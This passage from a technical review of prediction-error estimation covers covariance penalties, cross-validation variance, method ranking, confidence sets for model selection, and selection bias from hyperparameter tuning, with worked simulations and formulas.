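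Some other losses require a different covariance. For the deviance, which is twice the log-loss, it is the covariance between the response and the predicted log-odds. For a logistic regression with p coefficients, these covariances sum to approximately p in large samples. The penalty is then 2p/n, as in Akaike's information criterion (AIC), a standard tool for choosing between models.

The simulated responses can come from a different model than the one being evaluated. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* suggests that an analyst could test a fourth-degree polynomial with responses simulated from a sixth-degree one. This reduces the bias that arises if the smaller model is wrong, but makes the estimate more variable.

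### Cross-validation as a noisy penalty

In 2004 Efron showed that leave-one-out cross-validation is approximately a covariance penalty with extra randomness. Chunming Zhang (2004), in *Comment*, a published response to Efron's article, describes the construction behind the result:

1. Leave-one-out also adds a correction to the apparent error. For observation i, the correction is the held-out loss minus the loss under the full-data model.
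2. Keep the other n − 1 responses fixed. Draw a new response for observation i from a noise model centred on its held-out prediction, refit the full-data model, and recalculate the correction.
3. Over many such draws, the average correction is approximately twice the covariance between the new response and its own prediction.

Cross-validation uses one draw of the correction, whereas the penalty uses its average. The result resembles the Rao–Blackwell theorem, in which averaging out irrelevant randomness makes an estimate less variable without changing its expected value.

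In least squares, we can write the correction out. If the held-out error at a point is e, the ordinary residual is (1 − h)e, so cross-validation adds

$$e^2-(1-h)^2e^2=(2h-h^2)\,e^2 .$$

When the response is redrawn with variance σ², cross-validation's correction at a point averages $(2h-h^2)\sigma^2$, which is close to the penalty of $2h\sigma^2$ if h is small. With normal noise, e² has a standard deviation of 1.41σ², so the standard deviation of a single correction is larger than its average. At x = 6.0 in the polynomial example, e² was nearly 29 and the noise variance was 2, so the correction there was about 14 times its average.

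Zhang finds it unsurprising that the penalty varies less than the cross-validation correction, because the penalty estimates a fixed quantity while the correction mimics a random one. Zhang also notes that the result doesn't show how much the variance falls, and that it compares only the two corrections, not the complete error estimates. The polynomial example suggests that the reduction in variance can be large for the complete estimates too, at least when σ² is known.

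In a rejoinder printed after Zhang's comment, Efron wrote that penalties do better "at the expense of increased assumptions". If the noise model is wrong, averaging over it gives a stable but wrong answer. An analyst who believed that the noise variance in the polynomial example was 4 would have estimated the error as 3.99, which is a worse estimate than the one from leave-one-out.

Several discussants also doubted that the parametric bootstrap works when the algorithm selects its own model. One of them tested it on regressions in which AIC chose the features. Depending on the true model, the bootstrap's mean squared error ranged from slightly below that of a "model-free" alternative to nearly twice as large. Efron replied that his own experiments with model selection, though limited, were reassuring.

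A noise model can also create test data. *Cross-Validation with Antithetic Gaussian Randomization* (2024) adds artificial noise to the responses instead of leaving observations out. Suppose the responses y have normal noise with known variance σ², and ω is artificial noise with the same variance. Then $y+\sqrt\alpha\,\omega$ and $y-\omega/\sqrt\alpha$ are independent, because their covariance is σ² − σ² = 0. The analyst can train on one and test on the other, after correcting the test loss for the added noise. The method averages over K such pairs, using K noise vectors that sum to zero. Every observation stays in the training set, but the method again requires a believable noise model.

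### Predicting at new feature values

A hospital's next 200 patients won't have the same features as its last 200. Predictions for them are usually less accurate, because a least-squares fit varies less at the points that determined it than elsewhere. Rosset and Tibshirani calculate the difference for a correct linear model with normally distributed features. The variance of the predictions averages σ²p/n at the training points and σ²p/(n − p − 1) at new points. Adding the difference to C_p gives

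$$\mathrm{RC}_p=\overline{\mathrm{err}}+\frac{\sigma^2p}{n}\Big(2+\frac{p+1}{n-p-1}\Big).$$

The factor 2 in Mallows's penalty therefore becomes 2 + (p + 1)/(n − p − 1). The table shows the effect of this change for 100 observations and σ² = 1. The standard deviations for leave-one-out are calculated as if every point had equal leverage.

| Features | Average apparent error | Average fixed-X error | Average error at new points | Factor in the penalty | SD of RC_p | SD of leave-one-out |
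|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 2.06 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 2.27 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.02 | 3.04 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The correction hardly matters with five features, but with 50, the ordinary C_p would be about 25% too low for new patients. The corrected version is right on average, and its standard deviation is a quarter of that of leave-one-out.

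This precision again depends on knowing σ². Rosset and Tibshirani show that when σ² is estimated from the residuals in the usual way, the criterion becomes a fixed multiple of the sum of squared residuals. With one feature for every two observations, its variance is about 16 times as large as when σ² is known. The standard deviations in the table then rise to 0.15, 0.20 and 0.40, the same as for leave-one-out. A noise model is therefore a good replacement for held-out data only if the analyst has additional information about the noise, for example from repeated measurements.

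A wrong model for the mean causes a different problem. If an analyst fits a straight line to a curved relation, the apparent error already includes the line's misfit at the training points, so C_p remains valid for the fixed-X error. The misfit can be larger at new points, and the penalty doesn't account for the increase. In Rosset and Tibshirani's simulations with 100 observations and 50 features, RC_p did very well when the true relation was linear but very poorly when it wasn't. The formula also understated the extra variance when the features had heavy tails.

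RC_p⁺ allows for a wrong mean by estimating the extra misfit from leave-one-out errors and using the formula only for the variance. It is typically only a little better than leave-one-out because, for a given set of features, the two estimates differ by a constant and so are equally noisy.

Whether C_p or cross-validation looks better can depend on whether the target is the fixed-X error or the error at new points. In the 1986 paper, Efron fitted straight lines to 20 simulated datasets of 20 points each. When estimating the fixed-X error, C_p had a mean squared error of 0.35, compared with 1.60 for cross-validation. For the error at new points, cross-validation did slightly better, with 1.47 against 1.71, though 20 datasets are too few for that difference to be strong evidence.

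### The transplant simulation

In *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error*, Efron compared the main methods in a larger simulation based on data from 200 transplant recipients, 138 of whom developed anaemia. He fitted a logistic regression with 17 variables, counting the intercept, and treated its 200 fitted probabilities as the truth. From these he simulated 100 sets of yes-or-no outcomes for the same patients and fitted a new logistic regression to each set. He used the deviance as the loss. Because he knew the true probabilities, he could calculate the exact fixed-X error of every fitted model.

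Cross-validation with 20 folds of ten patients gave an average estimate of 1.16, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The true error averaged 1.07, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Training on 190 patients instead of 200 accounted for about two percentage points of the 8% overestimate. The .632 rule gave 1.15 ± 0.10, and the out-of-bag error of a random forest gave 1.12 ± 0.07. For each method, the table shows the root-mean-square difference between the estimate and the true error, as a total over the 200 patients and per patient, and the correlation between the two across the 100 simulations.

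| Method | Miss, total | Miss per patient | Correlation with the true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 48.8 | 0.24 | −0.58 |
| Covariance penalty | 34.8 | 0.17 | −0.61 |
| .632 rule | 40.7 | 0.20 | −0.64 |
| Out-of-bag error | 31.6 | 0.16 | −0.26 |
| Apparent error | 54.2 | 0.27 | not compared here |

The penalty's typical miss was 29% smaller than that of cross-validation, which did only 10% better than the uncorrected apparent error. But someone who knew the average true error, 1.07, and guessed it every time would have missed by a total of only about 24. All the methods did worse than this constant guess because their estimates tended to be high when the true error was low.

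*On The Smoothness of Cross-Validation-Based Estimators Of Classifier Performance* compares how close an error estimate is to two targets, the individual model's true error and the average error. The estimate is closer to the individual model's error only if its correlation with that error exceeds half the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the estimate's. In the transplant simulation, cross-validation needed a correlation of at least 0.43, but its correlation was −0.58.

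The penalty had two advantages in the simulation. First, Efron simulated the bootstrap responses from a logistic regression with the same 17 variables as the model that had generated the data. In practice the model is likely to be at least somewhat wrong, and Efron warns that the penalty could then be too low and typically miss by more. Second, he judged all methods by the fixed-X error, which the penalty targets, while cross-validation estimates the error for new patients.

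The bootstrap also helped estimate the size of the penalty. The estimated covariances summed to 23.1 on average, while the large-sample formula behind AIC gives 17. Using 17 would have lowered the estimated total error by about 12.

The good result for the out-of-bag error is harder to interpret because it estimates the error of a random forest, while the true error in the comparison was that of the logistic regression. Efron wrote that if this was a fluke, it was an intriguing one. The forest's estimate probably did well because it happened to be about right on average and varied little. When no method tracks the error of the individual model, such an estimate will come closest to the true error.

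### Why the estimates moved the wrong way

Efron wrote that the negative correlation is usually found for all estimates of prediction error, but "seems unexplained in the literature". The independence theorem of Bates and colleagues, published the following year, covers C_p and RC_p as well as cross-validation and explains part of the pattern. But it assumes least squares and normal noise, and it predicts zero correlation rather than a negative one.

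The yes-or-no outcomes may account for the sign. Suppose a model without features predicts the outcome of a fair coin by the share of heads in 100 earlier flips. If that share misses one half by d, then with squared error

$$\text{apparent error}=0.25-d^2,\qquad\text{true error}=0.25+d^2 .$$

With 60 heads, the apparent error is 0.24 and the true error is 0.26. The lopsided sample makes the coin look easier to predict and also makes the model worse. The correlation between the two errors is exactly −1. It is also −1 between the true error and either leave-one-out or C_p with an estimated variance, since both estimates are fixed multiples of the apparent error.

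The same can happen with features. If the outcomes in a sample happen to correlate unusually strongly with the features, the fitted probabilities move too far towards 0 and 1. This shrinks the residuals and lowers the error estimates, but the model does worse on new outcomes.

This fits Ping Zhang's finding that, for least squares, light-tailed noise makes the correlation negative. Noise from a fair coin has the lightest tails possible. If all 200 patients had the same 69% risk of anaemia, Zhang's formula would give a correlation of about −0.3 for a least-squares fit with 17 coefficients and equal leverage at every point. The simulated correlation of −0.58 was stronger, perhaps because the deviance penalizes overconfident predictions more heavily than squared error does.

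The coin example also explains a puzzling result in Efron's 1986 paper. Over 100 simulated datasets of 20 cases each, cross-validation's estimate of the average optimism of a logistic regression had more than four times the standard deviation of the penalty's estimate. But the penalty's correlation with the actual optimism in each dataset was −0.84, compared with 0.03 for cross-validation. For the coin, the actual optimism is 2d², while the estimated penalty is proportional to 0.25 − d², so the penalty is smallest when the optimism is largest.

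## Can a noisy score still pick the better method?

Many analysts only want to choose between two methods, so they don't need to know either one's exact error. Noise that raises both scores equally doesn't affect that choice. Wager (2019), in *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection*, a comment on Rosset and Tibshirani's paper, shows that a score can be almost useless for judging one method and still rank two methods correctly.

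### Three parts of a score

The argument is for squared error. Let f(x) be the average response of all cases with features x. No predictor can beat f, whose only errors are the noise $\varepsilon_i=y_i-f(x_i)$. Let $d_i=f(x_i)-\hat f^{(-k)}(x_i)$ be the mistake that the held-out model makes at observation i. The held-out error is then $\varepsilon_i+d_i$, and squaring and averaging gives

$$\mathrm{CV}_K=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i\varepsilon_i^2}_{\text{noise}}+2\cdot\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i\varepsilon_i d_i}_{\text{cross term}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i d_i^2}_{\text{excess error}} .$$

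The noise term is the score that the best possible predictor would get on this sample. It varies from sample to sample but doesn't depend on the method. Only the excess error measures how good the method is. The cross term averages zero because the model was fitted without $y_i$, so its deviation from the best possible predictor is unrelated to the noise in $y_i$.

Wager assumes that the root-mean-square mistake shrinks like $n^{-\gamma}$, with γ between 1/4 and 1/2. Flexible methods such as kernel smoothers can learn at such rates, while a correct regression with a fixed number of coefficients reaches γ = 1/2. The excess error is the square of the root-mean-square mistake, so its size is $n^{-2\gamma}$. The cross term averages n products of noise and mistake, so its size is $n^{-\gamma}/\sqrt n$. The table gives both sizes for normal noise with variance 1 and a root-mean-square mistake of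 exactly $n^{-0.4}$.

| Part | Shrinks like | 10,000 observations | 1,000,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation of the noise term | $n^{-0.5}$ | 0.014 | 0.0014 |
| Cross term | $n^{-0.9}$ | 0.00025 | 0.000004 |
| Excess error | $n^{-0.8}$ | 0.00063 | 0.000016 |

With 10,000 observations, the variation of the noise term is 22 times the excess error, so we can learn almost nothing about a method's excess error from its score alone. But two methods cross-validated on the same data have the same noise term. Subtracting one score from the other cancels it, leaving only the differences in their excess errors and cross terms.

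Suppose method B has twice the excess error of method A, and their mistakes are unrelated. With 10,000 observations, the gap in excess error is 0.00063. If we treat the held-out losses as independent, the cross terms add noise with a standard deviation of 0.00087, and A gets the better score about 77% of the time. If the analyst instead scored the methods on two separate datasets of 10,000, the noise terms would not cancel. The difference in scores would have a standard deviation of 0.02, and A would get the better score 51% of the time.

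More data would make the comparison on separate datasets even less reliable, because for γ above 1/4 the gap shrinks faster than the noise. On shared data the comparison improves, but slowly, because the ratio of gap to noise grows like $n^{0.5-\gamma}$, which is $n^{0.1}$ here. A would still win only 87% of the time with a million observations. Ranking is easier for methods that learn more slowly. With γ = 0.3, A would already win 97% of the time with 10,000 observations. Ranking is also easier if the two methods make similar mistakes, because much of the cross terms then cancels too.

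### Two propositions

Wager's Proposition 1 concerns a single method. Write Err* for the error of the best possible predictor, which is the variance of the noise. Then, as n grows,

$$\sqrt n\,\big(\mathrm{CV}_K-\mathrm{Err}^*\big)\ \to\ N\big(0,\ \mathrm{var}(\varepsilon^2)\big).$$

The limit is the same for every method that meets the assumptions. Proposition 2 compares two methods, A and B. If A's excess error shrinks faster than B's, or at the same rate with a clearly smaller constant, then the difference between their scores divided by the difference in their excess errors approaches 1, and so does the probability that A gets the lower score.

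Both propositions require the excess error to be of the expected size in nearly every dataset. A method that occasionally fails to learn at all, as XLM-RoBERTa did on the Yelp reviews, doesn't meet this condition.

Wager describes cross-validation as "asymptotically uninformative" about the error of a given predictor, meaning that in large samples Err* would be a more accurate estimate of that error than the cross-validation score. With 10,000 observations and γ = 0.4, Err* would miss the fitted model's true error by about 0.0006, while the score would typically miss it by 0.014. But the analyst can't report Err*, because it is an unknown property of the population. It is a benchmark, like the constant guess that beat every estimator in the transplant simulation.

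As with least squares, the analyst can still learn from the score how noisy the responses are, and in the example the score matches the total error to within about 1.4%. That may be all a company needs to decide whether to buy a forecasting tool, which is Wager's example of a case where the error itself matters. But the analyst can't learn from the score how much of the total error comes from the method's mistakes and how much from noise that no method could predict. In large samples, a rival method's score would estimate the tool's error equally well.

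### Boosting against forests

Wager illustrates the propositions with a simulation that compares a random forest with gradient boosting, which builds a predictor from many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the previous ones. Every dataset had 1,600 observations and ten independent normal features. The responses had noise of variance 1 around

$$f(x)=\frac{\mathbf 1\{x_1>0\}}{1+e^{-2x_2}},$$

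so only two features mattered. Wager scored boosting by ten-fold cross-validation and the forest by its out-of-bag error, and repeated the whole experiment 1,000 times.

The forests were noticeably more accurate on new data, but the histograms of the two methods' scores over the 1,000 datasets were almost indistinguishable. Proposition 1 implies this, since the noise term alone has a standard deviation of 0.035 at this sample size. Within each dataset, however, the two scores were highly correlated, and the forest consistently scored better.

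The noise terms cancelled even though the two methods used different splits, because both schemes test every observation exactly once. The setup slightly favoured the forest, because its out-of-bag error is close to leave-one-out, while ten-fold cross-validation trained the other method on 1,440 observations. The forest was in fact better, so this bias could only help identify the better method. In another comparison, it could hide a small advantage of the method trained on less data.

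### Why both methods need the same test cases

When two methods are scored on different test cases, as can happen with hold-out sets or random splits, the noise terms in their scores no longer cancel. Suppose an analyst has 10,000 observations and scores each method on its own random 20%. The two test sets share about 400 of their 2,000 cases, and the difference between the noise terms has a standard deviation of 0.04, more than 60 times the gap of 0.00063 in the example. With a common test set, that difference would be zero. Using identical folds also helps in full K-fold cross-validation, because the paired models then have the same training data and tend to make similar mistakes.

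Wager points to two established practices that use this cancellation. In shared prediction tasks, all competitors use the same split into training and test data. Statisticians compare two classifiers with McNemar's test, which uses only the cases that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose classifier A gets 200 of 1,000 test cases wrong and classifier B gets 180 wrong, including 160 that both get wrong. If we treat the two error rates as independent, the difference of 2 percentage points is only 1.1 standard errors. McNemar's test compares the 40 cases that only A got wrong with the 20 that only B got wrong. That difference is (40 − 20)/√60, or 2.6 standard errors.

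### How much test data a ranking needs

Wager presents the ranking result as already implicit in earlier work by Yang (2007), in *Consistency of cross validation for comparing regression procedures*. Yang asked which ways of splitting the data make cross-validation pick the better of two regression methods with a probability that approaches 1. Lei gives a simpler and stronger version of the theorem. Apart from technical conditions, it requires one method to be better by at least a constant proportion, and

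$$n_{\text{test}}\times(\text{excess error of the worse method})\ \to\ \infty .$$

The gap between the methods' prediction errors is of the same order as the worse method's excess error, Ψ, while the noise from the cross terms is of order $\sqrt{\Psi/n_{\text{test}}}$. The gap therefore grows relative to the noise only if $n_{\text{test}}\Psi$ grows.

For slowly learning methods, the test set can be small. Yang shows that about $\sqrt n\log n$ test observations are enough if the root-mean-square error shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$. For n = 10,000, that is about 921 observations, and the share falls towards zero as n grows. Any fixed number of folds also works, because each fold contains a constant share of the data.

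If both methods are correct regressions with a fixed number of coefficients, Ψ is of order 1/n. With ten folds, $n_{\text{test}}\Psi$ then stays constant as n grows. The cross terms remain as large as the gap, so the probability that cross-validation picks the wrong method does not fall to zero.

### Zero or the sample mean

Yang and Lei both use the simplest possible example. The responses are pure normal noise with mean zero. One method always predicts zero, which is exactly right, and the other predicts the average of the training responses. On one split, the sample mean's score minus zero's score is

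$$\bar y_{\text{train}}^2-2\,\bar y_{\text{train}}\,\bar y_{\text{test}} .$$

The first part is the sample mean's excess error, and the second is noise. The noise makes the sample mean look better if the test average is on the same side of zero as the training average and more than half as far from it.

Averaging over many splits reduces these mistakes but doesn't remove them. Yang proves that even an average over all possible splits of a given size picks the right method with a probability approaching 1 only if the training set grows while its share of the data goes to zero. We can use the formulas in the proof to calculate how often cross-validation picks the wrong method in large samples. The last column shows the opposite case, in which the true mean is three standard errors from zero and the sample mean is the better choice.

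| Share used for training | Wrongly picks the sample mean, one split | Wrongly picks the sample mean, all splits | Rightly picks the sample mean, all splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 15% | 94% |
| 50% | 35% | 8% | 90% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.1% | 38% |

The percentages in the two middle columns are the same for 1,000 observations as for a million. Leave-one-out wrongly picks the sample mean 16% of the time, as AIC does.

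In 1993, Jun Shao found that training on a small share of the data is a remedy when choosing the features of a linear regression. According to Yang, Shao showed that cross-validation finds the right set of features only if, as the dataset grows, the share of the data held out approaches 100% while the number of training observations still increases. Training on $n^{3/4}$ observations would meet both conditions, for example 1,000 out of 10,000, or about 32,000 out of a million.

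A small training set makes the sample mean's excess error larger and easier to detect. But the analyst then compares the methods at a fraction of the sample size at which they will be used. As the last column shows, training on 10% of the data would usually miss a real but modest effect. *Cross-Validation with Confidence* (Lei, 2017) adds that the best setting of a method often depends on the sample size. A lasso penalty that works best for 1,000 observations is too strong for 10,000.

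Whether the remedy is worthwhile depends on the purpose. For someone who only wants good predictions, wrongly picking the sample mean does little harm. With 90% of the data used for training, the excess error in those cases averages about 3.8σ²/n, or 0.04% of the noise variance with 10,000 observations. Wrongly predicting zero when the true mean is three standard errors away gives an excess error of 9σ²/n. Someone who wants to know whether an effect exists has more reason to worry about a false positive rate of 15%.

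Yang's simulations show the same contrast. They compared a straight line, a quadratic curve and a smoothing spline on datasets of 100 to 1,600 observations. When the true relation was a straight line, both the line and the quadratic were correct models, and more data did not help cross-validation choose between them at any fixed split. When the true relation was slightly curved, the choice was between the quadratic and the spline, which converges more slowly, and cross-validation chose better with more data. When the relation had a narrow dip that only the spline could fit, cross-validation selected the spline with little difficulty, even with 90% of the data used for training.

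The best scheme for estimating error may therefore not be the best one for choosing a method. Maillard (2021), in *Local asymptotics of cross-validation in least-squares density estimation*, cites a 1992 finding by Breiman and Spector that ten-fold cross-validation is generally better than leave-one-out for choosing a model, while leave-one-out is better for estimating the model's error. To choose the better model, only the sign of the difference in estimated error has to be right, and the sign is in doubt only for models that are nearly as good as the best one.

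### Keeping every model that might be best

Lei deals with the constant risk of a wrong choice without shrinking the training set. Instead of one winner, the method returns a set of models that should contain the best one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. With K folds it works as follows:

1. Take one candidate and compare it with each rival. For every observation, subtract the rival's held-out loss from the candidate's, using the same folds for both.
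2. Divide the average difference by its standard error. To calculate the standard error, first subtract each fold's own average, so that differences between fold models don't count as noise. A large positive ratio means that the rival looks better.
3. Record the largest ratio over all rivals.
4. Find out how large this maximum could be by chance. Multiply the centred differences by random normal numbers, one per observation, and recalculate the maximum. Using the same random number for all rivals preserves the correlations between them. Repeat this a few hundred times.
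5. Drop the candidate if fewer than 5% of the simulated maxima exceed the real one. Then test the next candidate.

The model with the lowest score always stays in the set, because no rival scores better. An analyst who prefers simple models can take the simplest one in the set. In the example with zero and the sample mean, this rule picks the sample mean only if it scores significantly better. Lei proves that for linear regression, the probability that the rule finds the right features approaches 1 as n grows, even with five folds, provided the 5% level is lowered slowly along the way.

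One simulation, based on a dataset that Shao had used, tested how often different methods picked the right model from 16 regressions. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation did not pick it more often as the sample grew from 40 to 640 observations, while Lei's rule picked it every time from 320 observations on. With 40 observations, Lei's rule did worse than the other methods because it often chose a model that left out a relevant feature.

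The set is also useful for choosing a penalty. In lasso regressions with 200 observations and 200 features, Lei compared 50 penalties. The set typically contained four or five of them, and it included the best one almost exactly 95% of the time. In data on 442 diabetes patients, the set contained five of 50 penalties, one of which used fewer features than the best-scoring penalty and scored nearly the same. The set doesn't correct a separate problem, which is that the lowest of 50 scores tends to underestimate error.

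In *Cross-Validation with Confidence*, Lei could justify the 95% confidence level for the K-fold version only by treating the losses from different folds as independent. *Black-Box Model Confidence Sets Using Cross-Validation with High-Dimensional Gaussian Comparison* (2022) gave a proof that allows for the dependence. The proof needs a stability condition on the differences between losses, which the paper warns is demanding. If two methods have highly correlated losses, the difference between those losses has a very small variance, and even a small instability can be large by comparison.

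### When stable methods have an unstable difference

That warning turned out to matter for one of the most common comparisons. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, prove that two lasso fits can each be stable while the difference between them is not. They measure this with the ratio

$$r=\frac{n\,\eta}{\sigma_V^2}.$$

Here η is the mean squared change in the loss on a new case when one training observation is replaced, after subtracting the change common to all new cases. The denominator is again the variance of an observation's validation influence, which is its expected held-out loss. When two methods are compared, "loss" means the difference between their losses. The 2020 central limit theorem that justifies the naive interval for the fold models' average error requires r to go to zero.

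Their main example is soft-thresholding, a close relative of the lasso. It moves every least-squares coefficient towards zero by λ/n, where λ is the penalty and n is the size of the training set, and sets coefficients smaller than λ/n in magnitude to exactly zero. One fit uses λ = √n and the other uses λ = √n + 1. The table shows how the quantities change with n. The rates in the last row and the exact rate of η in the second row come from simulations, as the proof gives only a lower bound for η.

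| What the analyst evaluates | $\sigma_V^2$ | η | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| One soft-thresholding fit | constant | $n^{-2}$ | $n^{-1}$ |
| Difference between two soft-thresholding fits | $n^{-2}$ | $n^{-2.5}$ | $n^{0.5}$ |
| Difference between two ridge regressions | $n^{-2}$ | $n^{-4}$ | $n^{-1}$ |

The instability comes from features that have no effect. If a feature has a real effect, its coefficient is far above the threshold in large samples, and the two fits always differ by exactly 1/n. If its true coefficient is zero, the least-squares estimate is pure noise of order $1/\sqrt n$, about as large as the threshold. The two fits then differ by 1/n if the estimate lies above both thresholds, and not at all if it lies below both. Replacing one observation moves the estimate by about 1/n, which carries it across the threshold with a probability of about $1/\sqrt n$. The squared change is then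 about $1/n^2$, so the expected squared change is about $n^{-2.5}$. One irrelevant feature is enough to cause this. In simulations without irrelevant features, the comparison was stable.

Bayle and colleagues simulated data with ten features, four of which had an effect, and a noise standard deviation of 10. They used ten-fold cross-validation on total sample sizes from 100 to 100,000. The intervals had the right coverage for a single method but were much too narrow for the difference between the two fits, and more data did not help. The lasso gave the same result, even when a tuning loop chose the penalty.

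For the soft-thresholding fits, we estimate that the variance of the difference between the scores in large samples is about 4.4 times what the theorem would give. If the difference is roughly normal, a 95% interval based on the theorem's variance covers its target only about 65% of the time. An analyst would estimate a larger variance from the held-out losses, because they include the effect of irrelevant features that happen to survive the thresholding, and an interval based on that estimate would cover its target about 85% of the time. Both coverage figures are for the average error of the fold models. Bayle and colleagues caution that common tests for comparing algorithms, including the corrected t-test, can mislead in the same way.

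These results concern error bars, so they don't contradict Wager's propositions about rankings. The two fits are nearly identical, so the analyst's choice between them hardly affects prediction. But a test that makes a trivial difference look significant can lead a researcher to report an improvement that isn't there. The results also leave Lei's set without a guarantee when lasso penalties are very close together, although it worked well in his simulation with 50 penalties.

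Bayle and colleagues offer an interval that is valid whenever each method is stable on its own. The analyst first calculates a 97.5% interval for each method's error. The lower limit for the difference is the first method's lower limit minus the second's upper limit, and the upper limit is the first method's upper limit minus the second's lower limit. This interval covers the true difference at least 95% of the time in large samples, but it loses the cancellation that makes comparisons precise. In the example with 10,000 observations and γ = 0.4, it would extend about 0.06 to each side, 100 times the gap between the methods. In the soft-thresholding simulation, it was several orders of magnitude wider than the invalid interval. Whether a narrower interval is possible when only the individual methods are known to be stable is an open question.

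## How wrong is the best score among many?

Choosing the method with the lowest cross-validation score often works well, but that score usually underestimates the method's error. Noise lowers some scores and raises others, and a method whose score happens to be lowered is more likely to be chosen. This selection bias occurs even if each score is unbiased on its own.

Suppose m candidates have the same true error, and each score is equally likely to land above or below it. If the scores are independent, the lowest one is below the true error with probability $1-(1/2)^m$, as Varma and Simon (2006) point out in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*. With five candidates, this probability is about 97%.

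The size of the bias depends on the noise that differs between candidates. If the scores are normal with standard error σ and any two have correlation ρ, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{lowest score}]=\text{true error}-c_m\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho},$$

where $c_m$ is how far the lowest of m independent standard normal values lies below zero on average. For 50 candidates, $c_m$ is 2.25. With a standard error of 0.04 and independent noise, the best score is therefore about 0.09 too low, so a true error of 20% would look like 11%. If the noise has a correlation of 0.75, the bias halves to about 0.045, since shared noise does not favour any candidate.

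| Equally good candidates | Bias, independent noise | Bias, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| 50 | 0.090 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 0.130 | 0.065 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. It shrinks if some are clearly worse, because noise then affects the choice less often. With two candidates and independent noise, the bias falls from 0.023 to 0.005 if one has an error 10 percentage points higher than the other.

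### Tuning on pure noise

Analysts often try many settings of one algorithm, such as different penalty strengths, and keep the one with the lowest score. Varma and Simon tested how this affects the score when there is nothing to learn. Each simulated dataset had 40 samples, 20 from each class, and 6,000 gene measurements unrelated to the classes. They tuned two classifiers and measured the true error of each tuned model on 20,000 new samples.

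The first classifier, shrunken centroids, pulls each class's average profile towards the overall average, then assigns a sample to the class with the closer average. Its one setting is the strength of the pull, which Varma and Simon chose by ten-fold cross-validation. The best score averaged 37.8%, although the true error was 50%. In 18.5% of the datasets the best score was below 30%, which could easily pass for a real finding. Varma and Simon tuned the second classifier, a support vector machine with two settings, by leave-one-out cross-validation. Its best score averaged 41.7%, and its true error was also 50%.

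Varma and Simon selected genes for the support vector machine separately in each fold. Selecting the genes once, using all the samples, produces a much larger bias. Varma and Simon cite earlier work in which this mistake gave error estimates close to zero on data with no real difference between the classes.

### When tuning makes the model worse

Noise in cross-validation scores can lead the analyst to a worse model, as well as bias the reported score. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed this with a flexible classifier that had a separate scale setting for each feature. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 64 cases and adjusted the settings step by step to lower the four-fold cross-validation error. The cross-validation error kept falling, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps on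 average and then rose, because further tuning fitted the settings to the noise in the sample.

They then compared this flexible classifier, on 13 benchmark datasets, with a simpler version that uses one scale for all features. The simple version is a special case of the flexible one, so with ideal tuning the flexible version would never do worse. But the flexible version's test error was significantly higher on seven datasets and significantly lower on only one. On a heart disease dataset with 170 training cases and 13 features, the flexible version had a 13% lower leave-one-out score, but it misclassified 22.8% of the test cases, compared with 16.7% for the simple version.

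Cawley and Talbot conclude that low variance matters at least as much as low bias in a score used for tuning, since adding the same bias to every score doesn't change which candidate is chosen. They suggest tuning fewer settings, stopping the search early, penalising extreme settings or averaging over several good ones.

More recent data suggest that serious damage is uncommon but not rare. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed tuning runs from seven large benchmark collections. In about 60% of the runs, no setting that had led earlier in the search had a lower test error than the final choice. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the default or the first setting tried, so it would have been better not to tune. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning could gain almost nothing.

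### Correcting the score

The standard remedy treats tuning as part of the learning algorithm and cross-validates the whole procedure. With five folds it works as follows:

1. Set one fold aside.
2. Run a tuning loop on the other four folds: cross-validate every candidate within them and pick the one with the lowest score.
3. Refit the chosen candidate to all four folds and record its losses on the fold set aside.
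4. Repeat this for every fold and average the losses.
5. To get the final model, run the tuning once more on the full dataset.

The analyst scores each outer fold using settings chosen without that fold, so selection bias disappears. Many people call this nested cross-validation, but it is not the same method as interval NCV.

The outer score estimates the average error of the whole tuning procedure when run on 80% of the data. It doesn't estimate the error of any one setting, because each of the five tuning loops may choose a different one. Eve and colleagues define their target the same way, so they count any harm from choosing settings on noisy validation scores as part of the procedure's performance.

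On Varma and Simon's pure-noise data, the outer loop gave shrunken centroids an average error of 54.2%, much closer to 50% than the tuned score of 37.8%. They attribute the excess over 50% to training on 39 samples instead of 40, since their outer loop was leave-one-out. But on pure noise, the expected error for new samples is 50% at any training size. A more likely cause is the class imbalance that also distorts leave-one-out estimates for the majority vote. Removing a sample leaves its class with 19 members and the other with 20. The smaller class's average is noisier and tends to lie farther from any given sample, so the classifier puts the removed sample in the wrong class more than half the time.

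With 50 candidates and five folds in both loops, the outer loop takes 1,255 model fits, on top of the 251 for tuning and fitting the final model. Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A Bias Correction for the Minimum Error Rate in Cross-validation*, propose an estimate of the bias that needs no further fits. Let $e_k(\theta)$ be the average loss on fold k with setting θ, $\hat\theta$ the setting with the lowest overall score, and $\hat\theta_k$ the setting with the lowest loss on fold k alone. Their estimate is

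$$\widehat{\text{bias}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\big[e_k(\hat\theta)-e_k(\hat\theta_k)\big].$$

For each fold, the analyst finds the setting with the lowest loss and calculates how much lower that loss is than the loss of the best overall setting on that fold. The analyst then adds the average of these differences to the best score. The sum estimates roughly the same quantity as the outer loop. Tibshirani and Tibshirani trained shrunken centroids on half of a set of 128 tissue samples with 4,718 genes. The best ten-fold score was 4.7%, the bias estimate 2.7% and the corrected score 7.4%, while the error on the other half was 8%.

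The table shows averages over 100 simulated datasets for each setting, all with ten folds.

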